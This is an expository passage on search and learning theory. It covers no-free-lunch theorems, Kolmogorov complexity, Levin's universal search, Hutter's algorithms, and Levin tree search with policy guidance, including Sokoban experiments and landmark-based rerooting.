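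Breaking the condition guarantees only that some method beats another on some measure of success. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer". Wolpert (2020) emphasises in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this doesn't show which method to use. Suppose the searcher knows that one of the three candidates is twice as likely to be good as each of the others, but not which one. The problems are no longer equally likely, yet every search order still averages two trials. Wolpert proves that, for search in general, every method performs equally well when averaged over all possible probability distributions on problems.

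Wolpert explains that a method's expected performance is its average performance over all problems, weighted by how likely each problem is. A method therefore does well if it performs best on the problems that are likely to come up. Wolpert calls such a method "aligned" with the distribution of problems. This alignment is the same fit between a generator and its problems that makes guidance possible.

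### Search without any knowledge

Culberson illustrates blind search with a scene from the film *UHF*. A blind man gives a Rubik's cube a random twist and asks his friend, "Is this it?" The friend says no, and the man tries again. Culberson argues that the no-free-lunch theorem describes this kind of search, in which the searcher knows nothing about the problem and learns almost nothing from the answers.

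To show how much has been left out, he takes one problem and removes the algorithm's knowledge of it step by step. The task is to colour the points of a network, using as few colours as possible, so that no two linked points share a colour. An algorithm that can see the network may work out the best colouring itself and submit a single candidate, although the computation may take extremely long. If the network is hidden but the algorithm knows that the task is colouring, it can still infer which points are linked from the colourings that come back. With less knowledge, it may know only that solutions are easy to check, or only that the scores come from some reasonably compact program. The theorem applies only at the last step, where the algorithm submits strings of bits and receives numbers without knowing what either means.

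Search is hopeless when the searcher knows nothing about the problem. If the candidates are strings of 100 bits and every string has a different score, a million trials will find the best string in about one problem in 10²⁴, whatever the method. But a searcher who knows that the task is to colour a network is not so limited, and Culberson finds it hard to see how discarding that information could improve the search.

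### If simple problems are likelier

Counting all problems equally amounts to assuming that problems almost never have any pattern, even though it may look like the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. To see why, we need a measure of pattern.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, or its description length, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have a very short description. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. A problem is a table of scores, which we can write as a string, so nearly all possible problems are patternless too. In such a problem,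 the scores seen so far don't help predict the rest.

The universal distribution instead gives more weight to problems with shorter descriptions. The weight of a problem f is proportional to

2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is its description length, so each additional bit halves the weight. A problem that takes 20 bits to describe is about a billion times likelier than one that takes 50. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution we would get by feeding coin flips to a computer as its program and seeing which problem it printed. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that it is a reasonable choice if we believe that some unknown program generated the problem.

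The universal distribution also makes assumptions. Description length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a preference for simple functions, including the choice of language, as a substantive assumption about which models are good.

Some search methods beat others under the universal distribution. Everitt and colleagues prove this by comparing two problems in which a single candidate scores 1 and the rest score 0. In one, the good candidate is first in the list, a position that takes a fixed number of bits to describe however long the list is. In the other, it is at a position that takes roughly log₂|X| bits to describe. The two problems have the same histogram, but the universal distribution gives them different weights once the list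 is long enough, so Igel and Toussaint's condition fails. A separate proof shows that the advantage extends to the number of trials needed to find the best candidate.

### Needles in haystacks

The advantage is limited. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, under the universal distribution, the expected number of trials still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, whichever method the searcher uses.

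Their proof uses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 1 at a single candidate (the needle) and 0 everywhere else. The silent lock is an example. Each failed trial rules out one candidate and reveals nothing more about where the needle is. With N candidates and the needle equally likely to be anywhere, the average number of trials is therefore

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

These functions are hard to search but easy to describe. A description needs only the needle's position, which takes about log₂N bits, and a fixed overhead of, say, b bits to explain that everything else is 0. The universal distribution therefore gives each of them a weight of at least 2⁻ᵇ/N. Whatever order the searcher uses, the numbers of trials for the N possible needles are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N. Multiplying each by the weight and adding them up shows that the expected number of trials over all problems is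 at least

2⁻ᵇ × (N + 1)/2.

Since b doesn't depend on N, this bound doubles whenever the search space doubles. It holds even for methods that no computer could carry out.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the constant can be tiny. If b is 20 and there are a trillion candidates, the average is at least 477,000 trials, but nearly all of that could come from about one problem in a million. The solver might get every other problem right on the first try, so such an average is a poor guide to how a solver usually performs.

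Everitt and colleagues add a similar caveat to a companion theorem for computable methods, in which the bound is a constant times the number of candidates. They consider this linear growth mainly of theoretical importance. For each method they construct the problem on which it does worst, and this problem's description is only slightly longer than the method's. If the method takes 100 bits to describe, the constant is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound exceeds a single trial only for search spaces of more than about 10³⁰ candidates.

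Needle functions also show that predicting a function's values is different from finding its maximum. Someone who predicts that every code on the silent lock will fail is right about 9,999 of the 10,000 codes but still doesn't know which one opens it. A preference for simple explanations can therefore make someone's predictions very accurate without helping them find the solution.

### Do real problems share structure?

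There are also no-free-lunch theorems for learning from examples. If every way of labelling things "yes" or "no" is equally likely, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on examples it has not seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorems have little to do with practical machine learning, because real datasets have much shorter descriptions than random ones. They argue that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, also favour short descriptions and so suit a wide range of tasks.

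In one experiment, the researchers turned each row from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into a small picture, then trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. The pictures had none of the spatial patterns that such networks are built to exploit, yet the networks still predicted the labels well. The researchers could explain most of this success by how few bits it took to describe the trained networks.

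They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for that sequence grew longer. An earlier model, GPT-2, favoured simple sequences even before training, when its weights were random, so the preference comes partly from the network's design.

These results are good evidence that one learner can handle many real tasks, but not that it could handle any task. People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so published datasets probably have more structure than an arbitrary problem would. The experiments also concern prediction rather than search, and a problem can be simple to describe even if wrong guesses give no information about where the solution is.

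Wolpert had already replied to arguments of this type in 2020. He writes that researchers who use description length to refute the theorems have assumed a distribution that favours short programs and shown that some algorithms do better under it. This is consistent with the theorems, which were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Goldblum and colleagues make an empirical claim about the problems people actually meet, while Wolpert argues that mathematics alone cannot prove that claim.

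His most striking example is anti-cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, a scientist fits several models to part of the data, tests them on the rest, and keeps the one that does best. An anti-cross-validator keeps the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods do equally well on new cases. For instance, suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s begins 1, 1, 1, 1. The rule "the next digit repeats the last" has been right all three times, and the rule "the next digit changes" has been wrong all three times. But the fifth digit can be 0 or 1, and each rule is right in one of those cases, so averaged over both, the rule with the perfect record has no advantage.

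As Wolpert says, nobody would choose anti-cross-validation in practice, but he adds that no one has managed to state mathematically the assumption that justifies preferring cross-validation. The example also shows why the theorems are a poor argument for blind trial and error. Half of Campbell's theory is "selective retention", which means keeping what has passed the test so far. If all problems were equally likely, past success would be worthless as a guide to new cases. So if the theorems showed that guidance is impossible, they would also show that nobody can learn from trial and error.

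### Where the first assumptions come from

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that we cannot fully answer Wolpert by saying that we learn from experience which assumptions work, because learning this is itself a learning problem. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems already solved provide no information about the next one.

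They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Each day there is one input, and only the creatures that return that number survive. The population is infinite and starts with every possible function in equal proportions. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer correctly on those three. On the fourth day, the input is new and only one in 19 survives. This is the rate expected from chance, so three rounds of selection did not improve the population's answers to the next input.

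The result changes if the first population contains more creatures with simple functions, such as "return the input". The survivors of the first three days are then more likely than chance to get the fourth right. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution probably started with this kind of advantage, because molecules can form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

This bears on the historical reading, in which all present guidance comes from earlier blind search. In the toy model, blind variation and selection produce useful knowledge about new inputs only if the first generator is already biased towards functions that suit the world. The usefulness of these functions does not cause the bias, so the variation is still undirected in Kronfeldner's sense. But the generator has some guidance, measured in bits, before the first trial. Trial and error can add a lot to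 this initial guidance but cannot have produced it.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner should favour whatever has a short description given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can predict better than this ideal learner only to the extent that the other method's code already contains information about the data. The ideal learner cannot be computed, and how much computation its relatives in universal search require is a separate question.

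### Searching with assumptions

The theorems do show that guidance needs assumptions about which problems are likely. On a set of problems that satisfies Igel and Toussaint's condition, a method's average chance of success on the first trial is exactly that of blind search, so average guidance is zero bits. A method that does better than blind search on some of these problems must do worse on others.

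The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, but a reasoner has to deal only with the problems it meets. A chemist who expects similar molecules to behave similarly would do badly in a world where chemical properties were shuffled at random among substances. That loss counts in the average, but it doesn't affect the chemist, because no real laboratory is in such a world. As long as the chemist's assumption holds, the chemist's guesses are better than blind, whether or not anyone has proved the assumption from logic alone.

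The same applies to AI systems that use a language model in their search. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the model proposes the structure of a solution and an ordinary numerical search adjusts its details. The model has learned from a large body of text and receives detailed feedback, so this is not black-box search. The paper predicts that the method will do well when good structures resemble those in the training data and certain other conditions hold, and that it will only tie with its rivals when these conditions fail.

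The theorems could support the residual reading only where a solver has used everything it knows and the remaining candidates are all equally likely to be right. For example, someone who can only submit guesses at a randomly chosen password on a well-made system has no better option than to try the candidates one by one. But whether a solver ends up in this position depends on the problem and what the solver knows about it, and the theorems do not show that every hard problem ends this way.

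Even a needle-in-a-haystack problem can be easy if the solver can use more than the scores. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies the search for a program that generates a given sequence of numbers. In one family of these problems, the program contains k unknown yes-or-no choices, and every combination except the right one scores zero. A search that sees only the scores needs at least (2ᵏ + 1)/2 trials on average, which is more than 500 million when k is 30. But the first number in the sequence encodes all the choices, and a solver that reads it can work out each choice with a few steps of arithmetic.

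Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into a score-based search saves at most one bit of search. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this limit applies to individual problems and not just to averages. His system avoids this limit by inferring part of a program's structure directly from the data, but it misses almost all programs except the kinds it can infer.

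## Must a universal problem solver try every program?

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a theorem about what a solver should do when it can check answers but has no idea how to find them, a question the no-free-lunch theorems don't address. One method, which tries every possible program, solves every problem of this kind in the best possible time, apart from a constant factor and a small added term. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) notes that Levin's 1973 paper gave no hint of how to do this. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract but let him include it.

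The theorem looks like strong support for blind search, because it implies that a solver with no knowledge can match the best expert up to a constant. The size of that constant and whether a solver has to work this way are separate questions.

### Levin's universal search

The method needs a quick way to check answers, as there is for factoring. It runs in rounds:

1. Set a budget of t steps, starting with t = 2.
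2. Run every program whose length l is at most log₂ t bits, and give each one t × 2⁻ˡ steps. Every extra bit of length halves a program's share.
3. Check whatever the programs output, and stop if an answer is correct.
4. Otherwise double the budget and start again.

When the budget reaches 1,024 steps, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Most of the programs crash or run forever, but the time limits keep them from blocking the search.

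The running time is easy to work out. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to no more than the budget. A round therefore takes at most t steps, and all the rounds up to a final budget T take fewer than 2T. Now suppose that some program of length l finds the answer in τ steps, including the check. It succeeds, at the latest, in the first round where T × 2⁻ˡ is at least τ. Because the budget doubles each time, T is then less than 2 × 2ˡ × τ, so the whole search takes fewer than

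4 × 2ˡ × τ

steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives half this figure, which is right when the last budget is exactly what the program needs. Either way, the search takes roughly 2ˡ times as long as the program it finds.

The factor 2ˡ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If there is a program that can factor any n-digit number in n³ steps, Levin search factors such numbers in a constant times n³ steps, even though nobody has discovered that program. But the factor 2ˡ can be enormous. For a program of 100 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. If the program needs a millionth of a second to run, the search could take 40 million billion years, about three million times the age of the universe.

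Universal search is orderly but blind, because a program's share of the time depends on its length and not on whether it works, and failures in one round don't change the shares in the next. Its preference for short programs, like that of the universal distribution, helps only if short programs tend to solve the problems. In the guidance formula, 2⁻ˡ stands in for the chance of success per trial, and trial and error has to find all l bits of the working program.

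Levin search goes through programs blindly, but many of the programs it tries are themselves well guided. For example, one solves quadratic equations by formula, and another opens a clicking lock one wheel at a time.

### Searching through proofs

Levin search multiplies the running time by 2ˡ on every problem, and it is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as computing it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that avoids both drawbacks. It starts from a slow program, or another exact specification, that defines the right answer for every input. It then runs three processes at once:

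- One process uses 10 per cent of the time to list all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answer as the original and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
- Another process, also with 10 per cent, calculates what these time bounds come to for the actual input.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program has the lowest bound so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on.

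There is no need to check the output, because the proof guarantees it. If the fastest of these programs has a bound of T steps, the run that is long enough to finish may last almost 2T steps, and the shorter runs before it add up to almost as much again. That makes 4T steps at 80 per cent of the machine's speed, which takes as long as 5T steps at full speed. The total time is therefore at most

5 × T + d × (time to compute the bound) + c,

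where d and c depend on the program but not on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a more complicated one takes a constant times n^2.81. If there is a method whose time provably grows only as n² log n, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices.

Blum's speed-up theorem seems to rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of five of the fastest program, because some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on large inputs. Hutter's guarantee avoids this difficulty by covering only programs for which a proof of correctness and a proof of a time bound exist, even if programs without such proofs are faster.

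The time spent on blind enumeration is now in the added terms. The constant c grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, c exceeds 10³⁰² steps. The solver needs to do this search only once if it keeps its place in the list of proofs when it moves on to other inputs of the same problem, but no physical computer could finish the search even once. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and presents his result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

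### Building on earlier solutions

Both algorithms start from scratch on every new kind of problem. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the theory behind the universal distribution, proposed that a solver should write new programs as lists of references to earlier solutions. Chedid thinks this idea deserves more attention, because shortening the program reduces the constant exponentially.

Suppose a solution is a program made of three 100-bit parts. Levin search needs about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, times the program's own running time to find it from scratch. If the parts are already in a library of 1,024 solutions, ten bits are enough to identify each one, so the new program is about 30 bits long and the factor falls to about a billion.

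Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a general limit on how much past data can speed up the search for a new problem's solution. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information the data share with the solution, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Each shared bit can therefore halve the search time. They also show that learning is worthwhile in this setting only because it saves time. With unlimited time, a solver with a reliable test could prove any provable theorem by listing proofs, without studying mathematics.

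Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* turns the idea into a working system that solves a series of tasks. The system spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs, which can also call on earlier solutions. If the earlier work doesn't help, the search takes only about twice as long as it would have from scratch.

Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 30 discs, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves, but a short program can generate them. Without training, the system could not get past three discs within a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on 30 easier tasks, each of which was to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general solution to these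 in about a third of a day and a general solution to the puzzle within about three more days, after testing about 94 billion beginnings of programs in all.

The successful program had ten instructions. The first three made the instructions from the earlier solution more likely to come up again, and the other seven solved the puzzle. By Schmidhuber's figures, this raised the chance of finding the solution from 4.5 in 10¹⁴ to 9.3 in 10¹¹, which is about 11 bits of guidance and left the remaining 33 bits to blind trial.

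Schmidhuber also gave the system a good deal of guidance by choosing the programming language and the order of the tasks, and by making some instructions more likely from the start. He calculates that restricting the language to the few instructions the solution needs would have raised the solution's probability to about one in a million. That restriction would have provided about 24 bits of guidance, more than twice what the system gained from its own experience. He also warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone, and that the system cannot devise a good series for itself.

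### Rewriting the search, and having only one life

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a problem solver that can change its own search procedure. A Gödel machine is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its goal. It searches for a proof that a particular change to its code would serve that goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change, which may replace the part that searches for proofs.

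The machine starts with a form of universal search over programs that write proofs. Its first improvement may therefore take extremely long to find, but it can search differently after that. Its main limitation is that it can't use an improvement unless it can prove that it is one. The machine would be a clear example of the historical reading, since it begins with blind enumeration but could end up doing very little of it.

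Levin search also assumes that a failed trial does no harm. Schmidhuber points out that if an agent's score is the total reward over its whole life, testing a single program would use up that life. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent for this situation. It treats every program as a possible description of its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. AIXI enumerates programs in its calculations without trying them in the world, but it needs unlimited computation for every action. Hutter also designed a limited version that does at least as well as any agent of size l that takes time t per action. This version needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ, which includes the same factor of 2ˡ as Levin search.

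### Where a good predictor's complexity comes from

These universal methods are simple to describe but either too slow to use or impossible to run. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be both simple and very general. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

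Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself have a description of about n bits or more. This is because every predictor fails on the sequence made by always choosing the opposite of what it predicts. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always repeats the last digit, that sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a very simple pattern that it gets wrong every time. A program for such a sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

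The result is less restrictive than it sounds, because the sequences that require a complex predictor take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute within 2ⁿ steps. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and uses one that matches the digits so far to predict the next. A short predictor can thus make up for its lack of built-in complexity by enumerating programs, but this takes exponential time.

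But enumeration cannot create that complexity. If a search lists programs in a fixed order and stops at the first one that passes a test, "the first program that passes this test" describes the result, so the result can be only slightly more complex than the search procedure and the test together. Any further complexity has to come from data, a richer test or chance events. In evolution, for example, the environment and random mutation can both supply it.

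Legg uses a similar argument to show that no one can identify the most general predictors by mathematical proof. These predictors have no short description, but a short program that listed proofs until it found one about such a predictor would itself be a short description of it, which is a contradiction. For reasonable formal systems, he expects the limit to be around 1,000 bits of complexity. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That would make trials unavoidable, but experimenters can still have good reasons for trying one design before another.

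### Is enumeration necessary, or only enough?

Levin's and Hutter's theorems show that blind enumeration is enough to match the best program up to constants, but not that it is necessary. If someone already has the best program for a problem, running that program alone does at least as well.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, comes closest to showing that a universal solver must try every program. He proves that a better universal search could reduce the slowdown from 2ˡ to a polynomial in the program's length l, such as l² or l³, only if P = NP. P = NP means roughly that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has settled the question.

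The proof is only a few lines long. It uses logical formulas with many yes-or-no variables, where the task is to find values that make the formula true. For any formula that has a solution, there is a program that contains the solution and prints it. This program is not much longer than the formula and runs almost instantly, so a universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would find the solution in polynomial time. Since this applies to every solvable formula, and many other problems can be translated into such formulas, P would equal NP. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich commented that he had always felt the effect of enumeration was unavoidable in such results but had not been brave enough to articulate it.

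Chedid's variation on Levin search doesn't fully avoid this obstacle, although its stated bound grows only with the square of the proof's length. His algorithm doesn't check a proof of L bits until its budget has reached 2ᴸ steps, and his derivation assumes that the budget never exceeds the running time of the program it finds. On any input that the program could solve in fewer than 2ᴸ steps, the search still takes time exponential in L.

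Trevisan's theorem is good evidence that a solver cannot match every program with little extra running time. However, the programs in his proof make for an unfair comparison, because each contains an answer that someone must already have found. The theorem doesn't establish how much slower a solver must be than programs that work out their answers. It also limits only the running time, so it doesn't show that the solver has to spend that time on blind trials.

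Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He writes that our brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so we must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing built in. He asks whether there is a "perfect" algorithm for the hardest search problems, one that no other algorithm could beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many cases. The question is open, and he admits that his view is "just a feeling". Accumulated knowledge could also explain the human example. Levin notes that such proofs are the work of many people who have read a huge number of papers, and Solomonoff's library would make their searches short even if their brains had no special ability to guess.

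Whether trying every program is practical depends on the constants. If an answer is 100 bits long, trying every possible answer takes at most about 10³⁰ checks, so searching for a 100-bit program that computes it saves nothing. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might in one minute find a 200-bit program that takes 10²⁰ steps to run. Finding a 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries. A solver that regularly finds solutions of that size must therefore get most of the bits from other sources, such as earlier solutions, data or feedback on partial solutions.

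## How far can good guidance cut the number of trials?

Levin's universal search gives each program a share of the time that depends only on its length. A solver that knows more about its problem can use a better rule. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, did this for problems solved one step at a time, such as puzzles and route planning. Their method, Levin tree search, follows a policy and has a proven limit on the length of the search. The limit falls as the policy improves.

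### How Levin tree search works

The possible sequences of steps form a tree. The root is the starting position, and each node is the position that a particular sequence leads to. A node's depth d is the number of steps from the root, and its probability π is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives those steps. For example, three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 lead to a node with depth 3 and probability 0.2.

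To expand a node is to check whether it solves the problem and, if it doesn't, to list the steps that could follow. Levin tree search always expands the node with the lowest cost, where the cost is

d/π.

The node in the example costs 3/0.2 = 15.

Dividing by π puts likely sequences first, and including the depth keeps the search from getting stuck. Suppose the first step offers two equally likely options, and one leads into an endless corridor with a single way forward. Every node in the corridor has a probability of 0.5, so a search that always took the most probable node might follow the corridor forever. Levin tree search gives the corridor's nodes scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and takes the lowest score first. A node on the other side with a depth of 2 and a probability of 0.25 scores 8, so the search reaches it after at most four corridor nodes.

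This cost has the same form as the running time of universal search, except that depth replaces the program's own running time and 1/π replaces the factor 2ˡ.

### Why the search cannot take longer than d/π

The search provably expands at most c + 1 nodes, including the root, before it reaches a solution of cost c.

1. The cost rises along every branch, because the depth goes up and the probability never does. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and everything it expands before the solution costs at most c.
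2. The expanded nodes form a smaller tree. A branch of this tree that ends at depth d contains d nodes besides the root, so the number of expanded nodes is at most the sum of the depths of all the branch ends.
3. Each branch end has d/π ≤ c, so its depth is at most c × π.
4. The sum of the depths is therefore at most c times the sum of the probabilities of the branch ends.
5. These probabilities add up to 1 at most. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, compare the probability to a litre of water poured in at the root. It divides at every fork, but all the branch ends together still hold no more than a litre.

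### A 50-step problem

Suppose a problem has one solution, 50 steps long, and every step offers four choices. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences, so the difficulty is 100 bits. The table gives the limit on the search under policies of different quality.

| Probability of the right choice at each step | Guidance | Left to trial | Expansions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (blind) | 0 bits | 100 bits | about 10³⁰ |
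| 0.5 | 50 bits | 50 bits | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 92.4 bits | 7.6 bits | 9,700 |
| 0.99 | 99.3 bits | 0.7 bits | 83 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the chance of getting a single step right, but over 50 steps the improvement compounds and lowers the limit by a factor of nearly six trillion.

Because of the same multiplication, one serious misjudgement can greatly raise the limit. If the 0.9 policy gives the right choice a probability of 0.001 at one of the 50 steps, the limit rises from 9,700 to 8.7 million. If it gives that choice a probability of zero, the search may never find the solution.

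Orseau and his co-authors suggest mixing a little blind choice into the policy in case the policy is wrong. If 1 per cent of the probability at each step is split equally among all four options, the limit for the 0.9 policy rises from 9,700 to about 13,900. But if the policy has completely ruled out a right choice, solving the problem takes about five million expansions instead of being impossible.

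### Could the search be much faster than the limit?

An upper limit alone leaves open the possibility that the search usually finishes far sooner. The 2023 paper therefore adds a lower bound. If A is the largest number of choices at any node and D is the average depth of the nodes just beyond those the search has expanded, then the number of nodes that cost no more than the solution is at least

(c/D − 1)/(A − 1).

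For the 0.5 policy, with D at about 50, the bound is nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ nodes, which is an enormous search. The bound assumes that the solver doesn't save work by recognising positions it has already reached by another route.

Changing the search method doesn't help in general either. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove that for every policy and every search method there are problems on which the method needs almost d/π expansions. In their proof, the solver can explore many separate corridors from the root in any order. An opponent then places the solution just past the explored part of whichever corridor has the lowest ratio of depth to probability. Like Culberson's opponent in the black box, this one can win only because the solver has no other information about where the solution is.

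The solver can also draw whole sequences at random from the policy and start again after each failure. If no sequence may be longer than m steps, and all the solutions within that length have a combined probability P, the expected number of expansions is at most

m/P.

For the 0.9 policy this means an average of 194 attempts of 50 steps each, which again comes to 9,700.

Sampling does much better than Levin tree search when there are many solutions. Suppose each step has two equally likely options and half of all 30-step sequences solve the problem. Sampling then needs two attempts on average, but Levin tree search goes through about a billion shorter sequences first. Sampling also needs very little memory, whereas Levin tree search has to store the nodes it has found.

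However, the solver has to choose m, and it never succeeds if m is too small. A solver that doesn't know how long the solution is can vary the length of its attempts in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. For the 0.9 policy, this raises the upper limit on the expected number of expansions to about 188,000.

### A thousand Sokoban levels

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Orseau and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The policy was a neural network they had trained on other levels by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a general-purpose planner that relies on heuristics, which are rules or estimates for choosing what to try first.

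| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, blind policy, at most 100,000 expansions per level | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sequence drawn from the trained policy | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 sequences drawn from the trained policy | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search, trained policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| Levin tree search, trained policy with 1 per cent blind choice | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
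| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The number of expansions varied hugely between levels. With the trained policy, Levin tree search solved 95 per cent of them in about 168 expansions each. Two levels accounted for about 3.9 million of the 6.6 million expansions, and on the other 998 Levin tree search needed fewer than LAMA. According to the researchers, the network learned only from the easiest 65 per cent or so of levels, which it could solve in a single attempt. As a result, it offered little guidance on the hardest levels, which therefore needed more search.

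The guidance itself came from trial and error, which fits the historical reading. Training took 3.5 billion steps, roughly enough to try every sequence of 16 moves on a single level, but most solutions are more than 30 moves long. The training was not blind, because the network earned a reward for each box it got onto a marked square as well as for finishing the level.

Learning is much harder to start when the solver can learn only from complete solutions. In a common training method, the solver begins with a random policy, searches each problem up to a fixed limit, and learns from the problems it solves. It discards the failed searches, which can be nearly all of them on hard problems. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) describes a program that also learns from failed searches. It groups the positions that a failed search reached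 into clusters and trains the policy to get from one cluster to the next. A search that never reached the goal still contains many successful routes to other positions, and learning from these routes greatly reduced the number of expansions needed for training.

### Landmarks

The 0.5 policy is impractical on the 50-step problem, but it would be practical if the solver could tell every five steps that it was on the right track. Each five-step search takes at most 5/0.5⁵ = 160 expansions. As with the clicking lock, the searches add instead of multiplying, so all ten take at most 1,600 expansions, compared with 5.6 × 10¹⁶ without the checks.

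Real landmarks may be misleading, and a solver that commits itself to a false one may never find the solution. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, describe a method that hedges its bets. In effect, it starts a new Levin tree search at every node it visits and divides its time among these searches according to a weight for each starting point. Nodes that look like landmarks get more weight. The number of expansions is then at most about

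(total weight / weight of one landmark) × (cost of the hardest stretch between landmarks),

if all the landmarks have equal weight.

In the 50-step problem, suppose the root and the nine landmarks on the way each have a weight of 1 and all other nodes have a weight of 0. The limit is again 10 × 160, or 1,600. If the search also finds 990 false landmarks, the total weight is 1,000 and the limit rises a hundredfold to 160,000, which is still a tiny fraction of the search without landmarks. In the best case, q evenly spaced starting points reduce a search of T expansions to q times the q-th root of T, up to a constant factor.

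Ordinary Levin tree search can't make much use of landmarks. The 2024 paper gives the example of a tree with two choices per step and a solution 100 steps down. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes are marked as landmarks, and one of them leads to the solution. Finding all the marked nodes and searching below each would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ expansions, compared with at least 6 × 10²⁹ for Levin tree search. The probabilities of the two options at a node add up to 1, so a mark can at most raise one of them from 0.5 to 1, which only halves the search. If the search restarts at a marked node, the 50 choices leading to that node no longer multiply the work below it.

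False landmarks, which don't lead to the solution, slow down every search method to some extent. If a tree has two choices per step and q landmarks, including false ones, and the solution could be anywhere within a steps below any of them, every method needs at least (q + 1) × 2ᵃ⁻¹ expansions on average.

The 2024 paper leaves open how a solver would find landmarks by itself. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tried two signals. One is the estimated distance to the goal, with more weight given to nodes that seem closer. The other is the layout of the problem. Their program groups well-connected positions into regions, such as the rooms of a maze, and gives more weight to nodes in regions it has barely explored.

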